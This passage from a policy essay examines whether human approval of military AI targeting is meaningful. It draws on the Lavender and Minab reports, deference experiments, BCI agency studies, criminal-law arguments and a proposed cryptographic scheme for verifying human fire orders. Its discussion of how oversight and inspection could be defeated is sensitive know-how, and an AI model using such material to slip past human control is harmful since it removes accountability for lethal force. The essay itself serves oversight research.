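In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military decisions, participants who received ethical advice from a robot often questioned its authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and none mentioned following the advice blindly. This seems to conflict with Holbrook's findings, but the study relied on people's own accounts of their reasoning, and its robot advised on what was right, while Holbrook's gave an opinion about a fact. An operator who rejects a machine's views on whether to kill might still accept its labeling of a vehicle as a launcher, and much of the decision to attack follows from that belief.

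### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known report of hurried approval comes from Gaza. In 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender to +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared their testimony with The Guardian. They said Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men it linked to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, with "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers also said the army had authorised wide use of the list after a sample check found it 90% accurate. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the men were on it by mistake.

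The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of approvals within seconds are probably wrong. Relying on a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

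It is undisputed that the army used software to help find targets and that people formally approved them, but accounts differ on how long the approvals took. The military's reply describes what its rules require, and the officer described what he or she did. Both could be accurate, but one person's account can't establish how a whole army worked.

Commanders may instead have decided that a 90% match was good enough. In that case, an approver with ten minutes rather than 20 seconds might still have had no authority to reject a man as a target because the evidence was thin.

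### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN, an investigation began in March and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the results had not been published when the article appeared.

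The review has not been released, and its known findings come from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026) summarised the American reports on 20 September. Years earlier, US intelligence had classified the site as military. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

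The openly partisan newsletter Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, turned this into a simple accusation, though its text lists flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts alongside overreliance on AI. None of these accounts describes software proposing the school as a target or choosing it from a list. AI's alleged role is that people took the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the file was sound.

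Psychologists call this an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because the automation raised no alert. The West Point experiment could not measure such errors, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice. The Minab case suggests that operators need to know what their software does not check. They need this knowledge as well as time at the console, because another hour studying the old file would not have revealed a school, while a few minutes spent finding a newer picture might have.

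The moderator of a Council on Foreign Relations discussion of the war noted that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had confirmed the use of AI and said that humans make the final decisions to strike. If a human made the final decision at Minab, that did not prevent the attack.

On 16 September, three days before Bloomberg's findings appeared, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Congress held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told lawmakers human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from campaign groups, research institutes and a university, and nobody from the Pentagon, so the hearing was a source of argument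 about military AI rather than of new facts about Minab. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still listing questions for lawmakers to ask the Defense Department about AI targeting and its protections for civilians.

### When people are the weaker part

People also pick the wrong target without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. The platoon had been fighting for 20 hours when radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gunners confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they shot at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded.

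Ramos had training, several sources of information and the authority to refuse, but was still wrong. He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

People sometimes overrule a machine when its output is correct. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

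Even Holbrook's results can support the use of machines. Suppose the robot had been right 95% of the time, instead of answering at random, and that the university participants had still followed it in 58.3% of disagreements. If its errors were independent of theirs, their final answers would be right in three situations:

- Both were right from the start: 0.721 × 0.95 = 0.685
- The person was right, the robot was wrong, and the person stood firm: 0.721 × 0.05 × 0.417 = 0.015
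- The person was wrong, the robot was right, and the person switched: 0.279 × 0.95 × 0.583 = 0.155

Together these make about 85%, up from 72% without the robot, so deferring to it, which had badly hurt their scores, would have improved them. On these assumptions, deferring helps whenever the machine is right more often than the person.

Evidence that military software reaches that standard in combat is harder to find. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. That is evidence of working faster and needing fewer staff, but not of fewer wrongful attacks. Task & Purpose reports that Joseph Votel, a retired general, also favours AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data quickly.

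The usual reply is that accuracy and human decision are separate requirements. Ramos's order was wrong, but it was clearly a human decision. Even if a machine never hit a wrong vehicle, no person would have decided to attack. In the same article, the retired general David Deptula, who planned the 1991 air campaign, similarly distinguishes AI that supports the steps leading to an attack from AI that controls them. Accuracy is also easiest to define for identification, because a vehicle either is a launcher or isn't. A test couldn't score in the same way whether destroying the vehicle is worth the expected harm to the people in the next house.

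This reply is correct, but it doesn't remove the conflict. If people overrule accurate software and make the results worse, as Douer and Meyer's students did, then requiring a human decision will lead to some avoidable deaths. Supporters can argue that the requirement is still justified, but they can't claim that it never causes any. Ramos argues that AI cannot replace human judgement in close combat on the ground, though it may work in the open sky or at sea, but his own story better supports giving soldiers a machine that can flag a possible mistake.

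A machine that could only warn against targets, and never suggest them, would leave the choice with people and might catch some of their mistakes. The danger, as Minab shows, is that people can come to treat the absence of a warning as permission.

### A minimum time or a refusal rate

A regulator might want something simpler to measure than an operator's state of mind, such as a minimum time for each approval or the share of proposals that operators refuse.

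A minimum time is most useful for showing that a target was not properly reviewed. Nobody can read an intelligence file, study recent pictures and consider the people nearby in 20 seconds. The same reasoning applies to a whole headquarters. The air war against Iran averaged more than 340 targets a day. At ten minutes each, approving them would take about 57 hours, or about seven people working eight-hour shifts, so two approvers could not have done it. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve them all in less than two hours.

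A long approval proves much less, because the operator may have been waiting for a timer to run out or, as in Holbrook's experiments, may have had nothing useful to look at. A short approval can also be misleading. An operator who has watched a launcher for 15 minutes may need only two seconds for the final click, so the measured time depends on when timing starts. A minimum approval time that is sensible for a planned attack on a building would make it impossible to stop an incoming missile.

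The refusal rate has a different problem, because it depends on the software as much as on the operator:

R = e × c + (1 − e) × w

Here R is the share of proposals the operator refuses, e is the share of proposals that are wrong, c is the share of wrong proposals the operator catches, and w is the share of sound proposals the operator refuses by mistake.

Suppose 10% of the proposals are wrong, and a careful operator refuses 80% of those and 2% of the rest. The operator's overall refusal rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 9.8%. A second operator refuses 9.8% of proposals at random. Their records show the same refusal rate, but out of 1,000 proposals the careful operator lets 20 wrong ones through and the other about 90.

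Suppose better software reduces the wrong proposals to 1%. The careful operator's refusal rate falls to 2.8%, although they are as careful as before. A rule requiring a refusal rate of at least 5% would fail this operator and pass the one who refuses at random. Operators who knew about the rule could also satisfy it by turning down a few targets each day without looking at them.

Even a record with no refusals may mean little. If 1% of proposals are wrong, a run of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no wrong ones. Such a record means far more when the run is long and investigators know from other evidence that the software often errs. If 10% of the proposals were wrong and the approvers accepted all 1,000 they received, they approved about 100 attacks on the wrong target. That would show that their approval added nothing, but not whether they lacked the knowledge, time or freedom to object.

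## Whether the operator feels, and is held, responsible for the act

An operator who has approved 1,000 attacks without refusing any may feel that they decided on every one, or that the software did. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. An operator who lacks it might take less care over an attack, and might sincerely deny having ordered it. A court could still hold that operator responsible, because responsibility doesn't depend only on how an act felt.

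### Measuring the sense of agency

Researchers can ask people whether they caused something, but people may give the answer they think the researcher wants. To measure the more immediate feeling of having caused it, many researchers use an effect called intentional binding. When someone presses a key and a tone follows, they tend to perceive the press as later than it was and the tone as earlier, so the gap between them seems shorter. The gap does not seem shorter when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the finger move.

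Total binding = shift in the perceived time of the action + shift in the perceived time of the effect

If the press seems 20 milliseconds late and the tone 25 milliseconds early, total binding is 45 milliseconds, and a real gap of 500 milliseconds feels like 455. Researchers measure both shifts against trials in which the press or the tone occurs alone. In a simpler version, participants estimate the length of the gap, and researchers take shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

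Researchers disagree about what binding measures. Limerick, Moore and Coyle (2015), in *Empirical Evidence for a Diminished Sense of Agency in Speech Interfaces*, describe a strong consensus that it measures the sense of agency. But a rival explanation is that people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time than they are. If so, binding would show only that an operator believed the key press had caused the explosion, not that they felt the attack was their own decision.

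### Saying "Go" and pressing a key

Limerick and colleagues tested the word "Go", which is also the word in Gubrud and Altmann's example. Participants watched a clock hand that went round every 2.56 seconds, and either said "Go" or pressed the Enter key whenever they liked. A tone followed, and they reported where the hand had been when they acted or when they heard the tone.

| Experiment | Binding with key press | Binding with "Go" |
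|---|---|---|
| First, 14 people | 45.6 ms | 45.9 ms |
| Second, 13 people | 94.1 ms | −10.1 ms |

In the first experiment, average binding was almost identical for speech and key presses. But the results for speech varied so much between people that only the binding for key presses was statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers also found a timing flaw. Participants judged that they had spoken at the start of the word, while the computer timed the tone from the end, about 300 milliseconds later. The tone therefore came about 800 milliseconds after the perceived action instead of the intended 500.

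The second experiment measured the delay from the start of the word and shortened it to 300 milliseconds. This time the averages differed a great deal, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

Limerick and colleagues conclude that speech reduces the sense of agency, but they report no direct test of the difference between speech and key presses. A rough calculation for the second experiment, assuming each person's two scores were unrelated, gives a difference of 104 milliseconds with a standard error of about 56, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiments suggest that saying "Go" feels less like causing something than pressing a key does, but a larger study would have to confirm this.

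The researchers offer two explanations for the effect, if it is real. Speaking, unlike moving a finger, competes with thinking for working memory. A key also gives people more evidence that they have acted, because they can see it and feel it move. The second explanation fits an earlier experiment by Coyle and colleagues, described in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, in which tapping one's own arm to cause a beep produced more binding than pressing a button. If missing sensations are the problem, a console that vibrated when it accepted a spoken order might solve it.

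### One button and four levels of automation

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people with no particular flying expertise to supervise a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared in its path, someone or something had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to put it into effect. The researchers divided these steps in four ways:

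- The participant did all three.
- Software chose the heading, and the participant set it and pressed the button.
- Software chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
- Software did everything while the participant watched.

A message then reported whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated how long the message had taken to appear, and after every nine trials they rated from 0 to 3 how much they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

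With each increase in automation, participants estimated longer delays and gave lower ratings. Each participant's estimates and ratings were negatively correlated across the four levels, at −0.84 on average. Automation had no significant effect on the estimates when the real delay was 750 milliseconds, and the researchers could only suggest possible reasons.

Three of the four arrangements ended with the same button press, but participants felt less that the press was their own doing when software had done more of the work before it. An operator who clicks to approve a target found by software may likewise feel less responsible than one who finds the target and then makes the same click. Like Douer and Meyer's students, the participants were broadly right about their own contribution, since they had contributed less when the software did more.

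### Feeling in control of a BCI

People using a BCI can feel in control when they are not. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) had 15 people move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping their left or right hand. An arrow showed them which way to move it. After each trial, they said whether they had felt in control.

When the cursor moved as directed without delay, eight of the participants felt in control on 84% of trials. A delay of 3.75 seconds reduced this to 58%. When the researchers reversed the cursor's direction, the figure was between 20% and 34%, depending on the delay.

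In another condition, which all 15 participants completed, the cursor moved at random, regardless of the brain signals. Participants still felt in control on 39% of trials, though individuals differed widely. Their sense of control depended on whether the cursor happened to go the right way. The decoder detected their imagined movements about as well as before, so poor concentration cannot explain the result.

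Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, compared a BCI with an ordinary key press. In their first study, 27 people pressed a key with a finger, then made a robotic hand press it by imagining a movement. A tone followed each press, and participants estimated the delay. Their average estimates did not differ significantly between the two methods, and a statistical comparison favoured "no difference" by about five to one.

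The equal averages are weaker evidence in the BCI's favour than they appear, because they combine two opposite differences. When the tone came after 100 milliseconds, people estimated the delay at 210 milliseconds with their own hand and 290 with the robotic one. At the longest delay, they estimated 624 with their own hand and 541 with the robotic one. The estimates for the robotic hand were thus closer to the middle of the range, as one would expect if people were less sure how long the gap had been. The experiment also had no condition in which the hand moved without the participant's will, so it cannot show how much agency either kind of press produced.

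A second study trained 30 new people over two days. The decoder correctly distinguished imagined movement from rest only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who felt more in control gave slightly shorter estimates (correlation −0.11). This correlation is far weaker than the one in the flight simulator, partly because Berberian and colleagues correlated averages, while Caspar and colleagues correlated single trials, which vary more. Still, the weak correlation is a reason not to treat binding as a precise measure of how responsible an individual feels.

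More recent work suggests that brain activity before a movement also affects the sense of agency. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (2025) studies a man with paralysis whose implant moves his hand by stimulating its muscles, as well as healthy volunteers with electrodes on the scalp. What people see may therefore not be the only source of the feeling, even if it was the dominant one in Evans and colleagues' experiments.

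Outside the laboratory, *What is it like to use a BCI?*, an interview study, found that users felt like the agent when the device produced the result they had in mind. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, an editorial in the journal *NanoEthics*, reports that users tend to deny responsibility for unsuccessful or harmful actions. A German survey by Schmid, Friedrich and colleagues, described in the same editorial, found strong support for holding users responsible.

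These findings matter for investigations. Suppose a decoder fires a missile by accident just as the operator is hoping to hit a launcher. The operator may sincerely remember ordering the attack if the missile hits the launcher, but sincerely deny ordering it if the missile hits a lorry.

Participants in these experiments caused tones, moved cursors and steered imaginary aircraft. None of them used a weapon, and nobody could get hurt. A soldier who has killed someone may feel responsible whatever the interface. The experiments also did not test whether people who feel more agency make more careful decisions. Berberian and colleagues left the related question of whether a stronger sense of agency improves performance for future research.

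### Is a decoded intention a criminal act?

Criminal law usually requires an outward act as well as a guilty mind. *Brave New World* (White 2008), a law review note on BCI-controlled weapons, gives two traditional reasons for requiring an act. Courts could not prove what someone was thinking, and it is unfair to punish people for bad thoughts that harm nobody.

The principle that the law does not punish mere thoughts does not clearly protect an operator who kills by brain-computer interface (BCI). The victim is dead, so a trial would be punishing more than a thought. The device may also have recorded the operator's brain activity at the moment of the attack. Courts have never had such evidence before, though a decoder's record only estimates what the operator intended.

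The law's wording is a bigger obstacle. Allan McCay argues in *Neurobionic Revenge Porn and the Criminal Law* that acting through a BCI fits none of the law's usual categories of bodily actions, omissions and certain kinds of status. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, has no general definition of a criminal act. According to White, its drafters left one out because they could not agree on how to treat failures to act. Since courts may not extend a crime to cover conduct that was not already illegal, a BCI operator could argue that they did nothing the statute punishes.

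Thompson (2021), in *Committing Crimes with BCIs*, looks for the missing act in three places: the firing of the user's brain cells, the user's mental states, and the electrical activity in the device. He chooses among them with two tests modelled on how courts establish causes. Under the "but-for" test, an event is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Under the second test, an event is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. If two operators order the same strike at the same instant, and either order would have been enough, the death would still have happened had only one of them given the order, so both orders fail the but-for test but pass the second.

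Thompson concludes that the act is either the brain activity or the device's electrical activity, depending on how well the device works as part of the user. If the device works almost like a limb, its activity can presumably count as the user's conduct, much as an arm's movement does.

The law could treat the brain activity without which the victim would have lived as the operator's act, but this test would not distinguish orders from accidents. A stray thought that sets off a weapon would also meet it. Courts would still have to ask whether the operator produced the brain activity voluntarily.

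Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues (2018), in *Doing Things with Thoughts*, want the law to recognise some, but not all, events caused through BCIs as actions. Imagining a button press in order to fire is a good candidate. If a device monitored the soldier's mood and fired when it detected fear, the shot would not be the soldier's action, because the soldier would have done nothing to set it off. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* uses a stricter test from the philosopher Alfred Mele. The user's intention must accurately represent the movement and guide it while it happens, and an accidental shot meets neither condition.

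Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020), in *When Thinking is Doing*, also want to widen the legal definition of action beyond "willed bodily movement". This seems right for deliberate acts, since otherwise a soldier could murder a prisoner through a brain-computer interface and escape conviction because he made no bodily movement.

White's greater worry is that a BCI weapon might fire before the operator consciously intends anything or can stop it. Prosecutors might then be unable to prove a voluntary act or a guilty mind. He relies heavily on Libet's experiments, whose meaning is disputed. Even without them, his conclusion holds for a weapon that fires as soon as the brain recognises a target, but not for one that waits for the operator to deliberately imagine a press.

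### Three operators who kill the same driver

Suppose a launcher and a lorry carrying drainage pipes stand side by side on the road. In each of three versions of the attack, the missile hits the lorry and kills its driver. The operator using a cursor means to mark the launcher, but the click selects the lorry, and they fire without checking the close-up. The operator using a microphone sees the software propose the lorry and says "No", which the system registers as "Go". The operator using a BCI sees the same proposal and, while still deciding, imagines pressing the button, which the decoder registers as an order. Miller (2021), in *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, warns of this kind of mistake because the brain activity behind vividly imagining an act may differ only subtly from the activity behind intending it.

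| Interface | What the operator wanted | What they could have foreseen | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | To hit the launcher | A click between two close objects can select the wrong one | Check the close-up before firing |
| Voice | To refuse | Short words are easy to mishear, if anyone had told them | Use a more distinctive word, or say "Stop" if there was time |
| BCI | Nothing yet | Some thoughts will set off the weapon, if they knew the error rate | Disarm the weapon while thinking |

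An operator who selects the wrong target with a cursor is the easiest to blame, because the mistake was visible on the screen and a moment's attention would have caught it. If the system misinterprets a spoken command, the operator who chose the right target and said so is at fault only if they ignored a rule about which words to use or failed to stop an attack they could see coming.

The operator using the brain-computer interface was considering whether to attack, as the law of war requires. People can't reliably avoid picturing an action while they decide whether to perform it, so an interface that fires in response to such thoughts makes a conscientious operator more dangerous than one who never hesitates.

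The outward-act requirement is a poor way to distinguish these cases. The operator who said "No" was trying to prevent the attack, but moved their lips and made a sound, and so comes closer to meeting the requirement than the operator with the BCI.

None of the three intended to kill a civilian. The Rome Statute's general rule requires intent and knowledge, which would rule out a conviction for wilful killing. But White notes that other international tribunals have accepted recklessness for grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, and that it is unclear which standard the International Criminal Court would apply. If it accepted recklessness, a charge would depend on whether the operator knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

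Using an unreliable device can count against the user. Rainey and colleagues compare Sam, who punches a man during an argument, with Bob, whose BCI-controlled robotic arm does the same. If Sam says he did not mean it, few people will believe him. Bob's denial is harder to dismiss because the device may have misread his brain signals. His limited control seems to reduce his responsibility, but he knew about the limits and used the arm anyway, which in an extreme case might be reckless.

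In the earlier examples, the software wrongly heard "Go" once every 100 hours, and the BCI with a separate confirmation produced a false order about once every 17. If errors occur at random, the chance of at least one false order in an eight-hour shift is about 8% with the microphone and 38% with the BCI. Someone who knew the 38% figure and kept a loaded weapon connected to the BCI all day could hardly claim that an accidental shot was unforeseeable.

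Ethicists disagree about who should bear the risk that a brain-computer interface (BCI) will do something its user did not intend. According to the review *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, some would hold users responsible for unintended actions, as the law does with drivers and dog owners, while others would treat those actions as defects in the device. *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces* (2024) compares BCIs to other complex tools and argues that one can judge a user's moral guilt without first knowing whether the device decoded the user's brain signals correctly. On that approach, one would ask what the operator was trying to do and what risks they accepted, as with any other weapon.

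Rainey and colleagues think it also matters whether the user needs the device or merely enjoys it. Someone with paralysis has a good reason to accept an imperfect BCI. A soldier with working hands does not, but may be ordered to wear one, in which case the person who gave the order made the choice that created most of the risk.

### Widening the responsibility of commanders

White similarly concludes that punishing the operator alone puts too much of the blame on one position if the operator is merely the last person in a long chain. But if nobody can be punished, states gain a reason to develop weapons that let their forces escape the law.

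As White summarises existing law, a commander is responsible for subordinates' war crimes if the commander knew of the crimes, or had information that should have raised suspicion, and did not take appropriate measures to prevent them. White would extend this responsibility to people who approve a weapon that creates an unreasonable risk of war crimes. They could include senior officers and civilian developers with access to secret data on the weapon's accuracy. He hopes the threat of prosecution would lead engineers to build more predictable weapons.

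His proposal puts responsibility on people who can see error rates that an operator may never learn. But it changes command responsibility more than he acknowledges. The existing rule concerns a failure to prevent someone else's crime. If the BCI operator committed no crime, because they neither acted nor intended anything, the commander had no crime to prevent. An engineer is also usually nobody's superior. A new offence of recklessly fielding an unreliable weapon would fit commanders and engineers better, because it would punish them for their own decisions.

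### Should the operator have to move a muscle in order to feel responsible?

One might argue that a rule should require a physical movement before every attack, because people feel more responsible for what they do with their bodies and people who feel responsible take more care.

There is little evidence for the first step. The comparison between speech and key presses is inconclusive, and Caspar and colleagues found no overall difference between a real hand and a robotic one. Participants in Berberian and colleagues' study felt more responsible for the same button press when they had also chosen and set the heading, which suggests giving operators more of the decision instead of changing the physical control.

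The second step is plausible, but these studies did not test it. Even if it is true, a feeling of responsibility is a poor guide to what someone contributed, as the random cursor shows. A person who only presses a button when a light comes on might feel responsible for every attack. An officer who approves an error-prone system from an office may feel nothing when it kills a driver months later, but still deserve much of the blame.

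There are better reasons to require a movement than making the operator feel responsible. A switch press is harder to mistake for a passing thought than a brain signal is, and having to move gives the operator a moment to stop. Both reasons apply even if the operator feels no responsibility for the act.

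## Rules for the interface and proof that a human decided

Gubrud and Altmann answered their own question with a rule about actions. An autonomous weapons treaty, Gubrud and Altmann suggested, might require an "unmistakable, undeniable, affirmative action" from the operator at two points:

- **To select the target**, whenever there is any ambiguity, for example because the system has indicated several candidates.
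- **To start the attack**, every time.

The treaty might also require some "handshaking" between operator and system as confirmation, and it might prohibit control by brain-computer interface (BCI). These suggestions are tentative, but the operator's duties are firmer. The operator must have enough control to make unintended engagements "nearly impossible", and must refuse to use a system that doesn't provide that control.

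The three adjectives set different requirements. "Affirmative" excludes silence, so letting a veto period run out is not enough. An unmistakable action is one the system cannot confuse with anything else at the time. An undeniable action is one the operator cannot later claim never to have taken. If the software registers a shouted "No" as "Go", a clear recording may make the shout hard to deny, but the shout was not unmistakable.

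Under this rule, an operator with a single candidate can just say "Go", since the command can't refer to anything else. But Gubrud and Altmann's examples of ambiguity concern targets that the system has indicated. If software draws a box around one of eight vehicles, it has indicated only one, so the operator could skip selecting a target precisely when the software has done most of the narrowing. The rule would be safer if it counted every object in view that the operator could have meant as a candidate, or if it required the operator to select a target every time, which adds one click.

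They did not describe the handshake. A read-back of what the system understood would work, as long as the operator then had to confirm it. For a cursor, a close-up of the marked vehicle could replace the read-back.

They allowed one exception, for systems that shoot down incoming missiles or shells. Even these should wait for a human decision until safety requires an automatic response, and they must never attack people by themselves. States have been less demanding. Puscas quotes the UN experts' 2020 report, in which effective human control "may not necessarily equate to direct, manual control" and can include limits on the weapon and on where it operates.

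### Judging without the machine

Gubrud and Altmann also wanted the commander to distinguish combatants from civilians and weigh the expected harm "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". Taken literally, the ban on preprocessing excludes nearly every weapon with a screen. A digital camera calculates colours from sensor readings and compresses the video before sending it, and a radar display is entirely calculated. The raw data are numbers that no commander could judge.

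A more practical test would be to remove the boxes, labels and confidence scores and ask whether the commander could still justify the attack. A commander who can point to the launch tubes has not relied on the software, even if a box first drew their attention to the vehicle. If the vehicle is two pixels wide on the screen, the commander has to get a better picture or hold fire.

Even this version would be demanding now. Clark, a Hudson Institute analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, said the Pentagon used a lot of AI decision support to plan strikes in the war against Iran. If analysts in such a campaign had to rebuild the case for each target from unlabelled pictures and original reports, the force would need far more analysts or have to attack fewer targets. Gubrud and Altmann would presumably accept attacking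 fewer targets.

Some targets cannot meet the test. Nobody can recognise a hostile radar by looking at its pulses, so a commander who attacks one has to trust a machine's comparison with a signal library. For such targets, a treaty could at most require independent tests of the recognition software, along with other evidence that the target is where the software places it.

### The four interfaces under these rules

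| Interface | Selecting among several vehicles | Starting the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor with a separate firing control | Passes if the operator can point anywhere and see what the click selected | Passes |
| The word "Go" alone | Fails, because it names no target | Doubtful, because it is easy to mishear |
| Active BCI | Possible, by steering a cursor | Fails at present error rates |
| Reactive BCI | Fails | Fails |

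The Ukrainian test pilot who chased the SUV saw a close-up after marking it and before choosing "pixel lock", so his interface nearly meets the whole standard. A module that marks the target and takes control with one switch combines the two acts, so it would fail the standard on a road with several vehicles.

A one-word spoken command could count as the second act if the operator had already marked the launcher and the designers replaced "Go" with a word that people rarely say for other reasons. A full spoken order could also count if it described only one vehicle and the operator confirmed the read-back.

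Imagining a button press in order to fire is an affirmative act, so an active BCI meets that part of the standard. But decoders still confuse this act with other brain activity, so it is not unmistakable. Nor is it undeniable, since the operator can always blame the decoder. A second mental command would reduce the number of false orders, but the operator could still blame the decoder. A reactive BCI fails even the requirement for an affirmative act, because the brain's response to a picture isn't something the operator does.

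Even if the standard already excludes today's BCIs, an explicit ban would be easier to inspect, because inspectors can see a headset on a console but would have to test a decoder at length to establish its error rate. Armies would also lose little if Gubrud and Altmann are right that people have exaggerated the tactical benefits. But a ban would exclude an operator with paralysis whose implant might one day be as reliable as a mouse. Requiring a separate physical confirmation, such as a switch or a held gaze, would achieve most of what the ban does without excluding that operator. A ban on *control* by BCI would still allow a cap that only warns a soldier about something in view.

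### Two controls in safety engineering

Engineers separated dangerous functions in this way long before autonomous weapons became a concern. In a typical combat aircraft, the pilot must set a master arm switch before the trigger or release button will work, so bumping one control does not fire or release a weapon.

NASA applies a general version of the principle to its spacecraft. A system must tolerate at least one inadvertent operator action without a catastrophe, and an analysis of human error determines whether it must tolerate two or more. "Operator" includes people in control centres on the ground. A drone that fired on a single click would fail this test, while one that required two controls would pass unless a single slip, such as an accidental double-click, could work both. The second control should therefore need a different movement.

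These safeguards protect against slips. An operator who mistakes a lorry for a launcher will still arm and fire the weapon correctly. The second action also stops being a separate check if it always follows the first out of habit.

Having two controls also does not guarantee that a person operates them. A 2019 briefing published by NDIA, the American defence industry association, found that the Pentagon's 2007 safety guidance for unmanned systems allowed autonomous systems to take over any function and did not ensure a human in the loop at any level. The Pentagon issued a new guide in 2021.

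### "Positive human actions" in nuclear law

Section 1638 of the US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, contains a phrase that sounds much like Gubrud and Altmann's. The section makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons.

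The campaign group Encode, which helped develop the provision, wrote in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision keeps final authorization "firmly under human control". The text is weaker than that, because it is a statement of policy that uses the verb "should" and treats the requirement for human action as an existing principle that AI ought not to erode. The actions it mentions carry out a decision the President has already made. The section doesn't define a positive action, although an officer turning a key would clearly qualify. It also doesn't apply to conventional weapons.

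The Senate Armed Services Committee approved firmer wording in June 2026, in its draft of the act for fiscal year 2027. The draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* reports that the committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 15 June. The draft omits a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed on using AI for nuclear targeting. If the draft became law, AI could therefore still help choose a warhead's target, as long as people decided to launch the weapon.

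### How the evidence trail works

A rule about the operator's actions needs a way to check that the operator performed them. Inspecting the software would not work, because armies would consider it far too intrusive and, as Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible*, could upload a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, written with Altmann, adds that even well-documented code is hard to interpret, let alone deliberately obscured code. Gubrud and Altmann propose checking after an attack whether a human commanded it. The 2013 paper sketched the method, and Altmann later filled in some details.

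1. **Recording.** The console stores the video and data the operator saw, the commands it received, and a second video showing the operator's hands on the controls. It also stores codes identifying the operator and the commander. These codes might sit in physical keys that the two people must keep with them and without which the weapon won't work.
2. **Cutting.** The system takes the stretch from just before the selection to shortly after the order to fire. This is the primary record, and the state keeps it in what Altmann calls a "black box".
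3. **Hashing.** A program calculates a hash of the record, which is a short code that changes if the record changes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Altering one pixel in the video changes about half of them, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code.
4. **Stamping.** A "glass box" on the console stores the hash and the time of the order to fire. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a "use of force identifier". The box is "glass" because outsiders know exactly what hardware and software it contains.
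5. **Matching.** A glass box on the weapon detects the shot and records its time, together with a hash of the weapon's own data. Straight after the attack, the console sends its identifier to this box over the communication link, which shows that the two were in contact.
6. **Checking.** Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the codes from both boxes. Months later, they may ask the state for the original record of a particular attack. They calculate its hash again and compare it with the one they hold.

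Inspectors could choose which attacks to check at random or in response to suspicions. If 2% of a state's attacks had no valid human order behind them, a random check of 100 attacks would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one, provided that the records exposed them.

### Three launches and two clocks

The order to fire must come before the shot to have caused it. Suppose an inspector compares three launches by the drone above the road, and each box's clock may be off by up to half a second.

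| Launch | Order at the console | Shot at the weapon | Recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14:03:12.0 | 14:03:13.4 | 1.4 s after the order |
| Second | 14:05:40.0 | 14:05:38.2 | 1.8 s before the order |
| Third | 14:09:21.0 | 14:09:21.3 | 0.3 s after the order |

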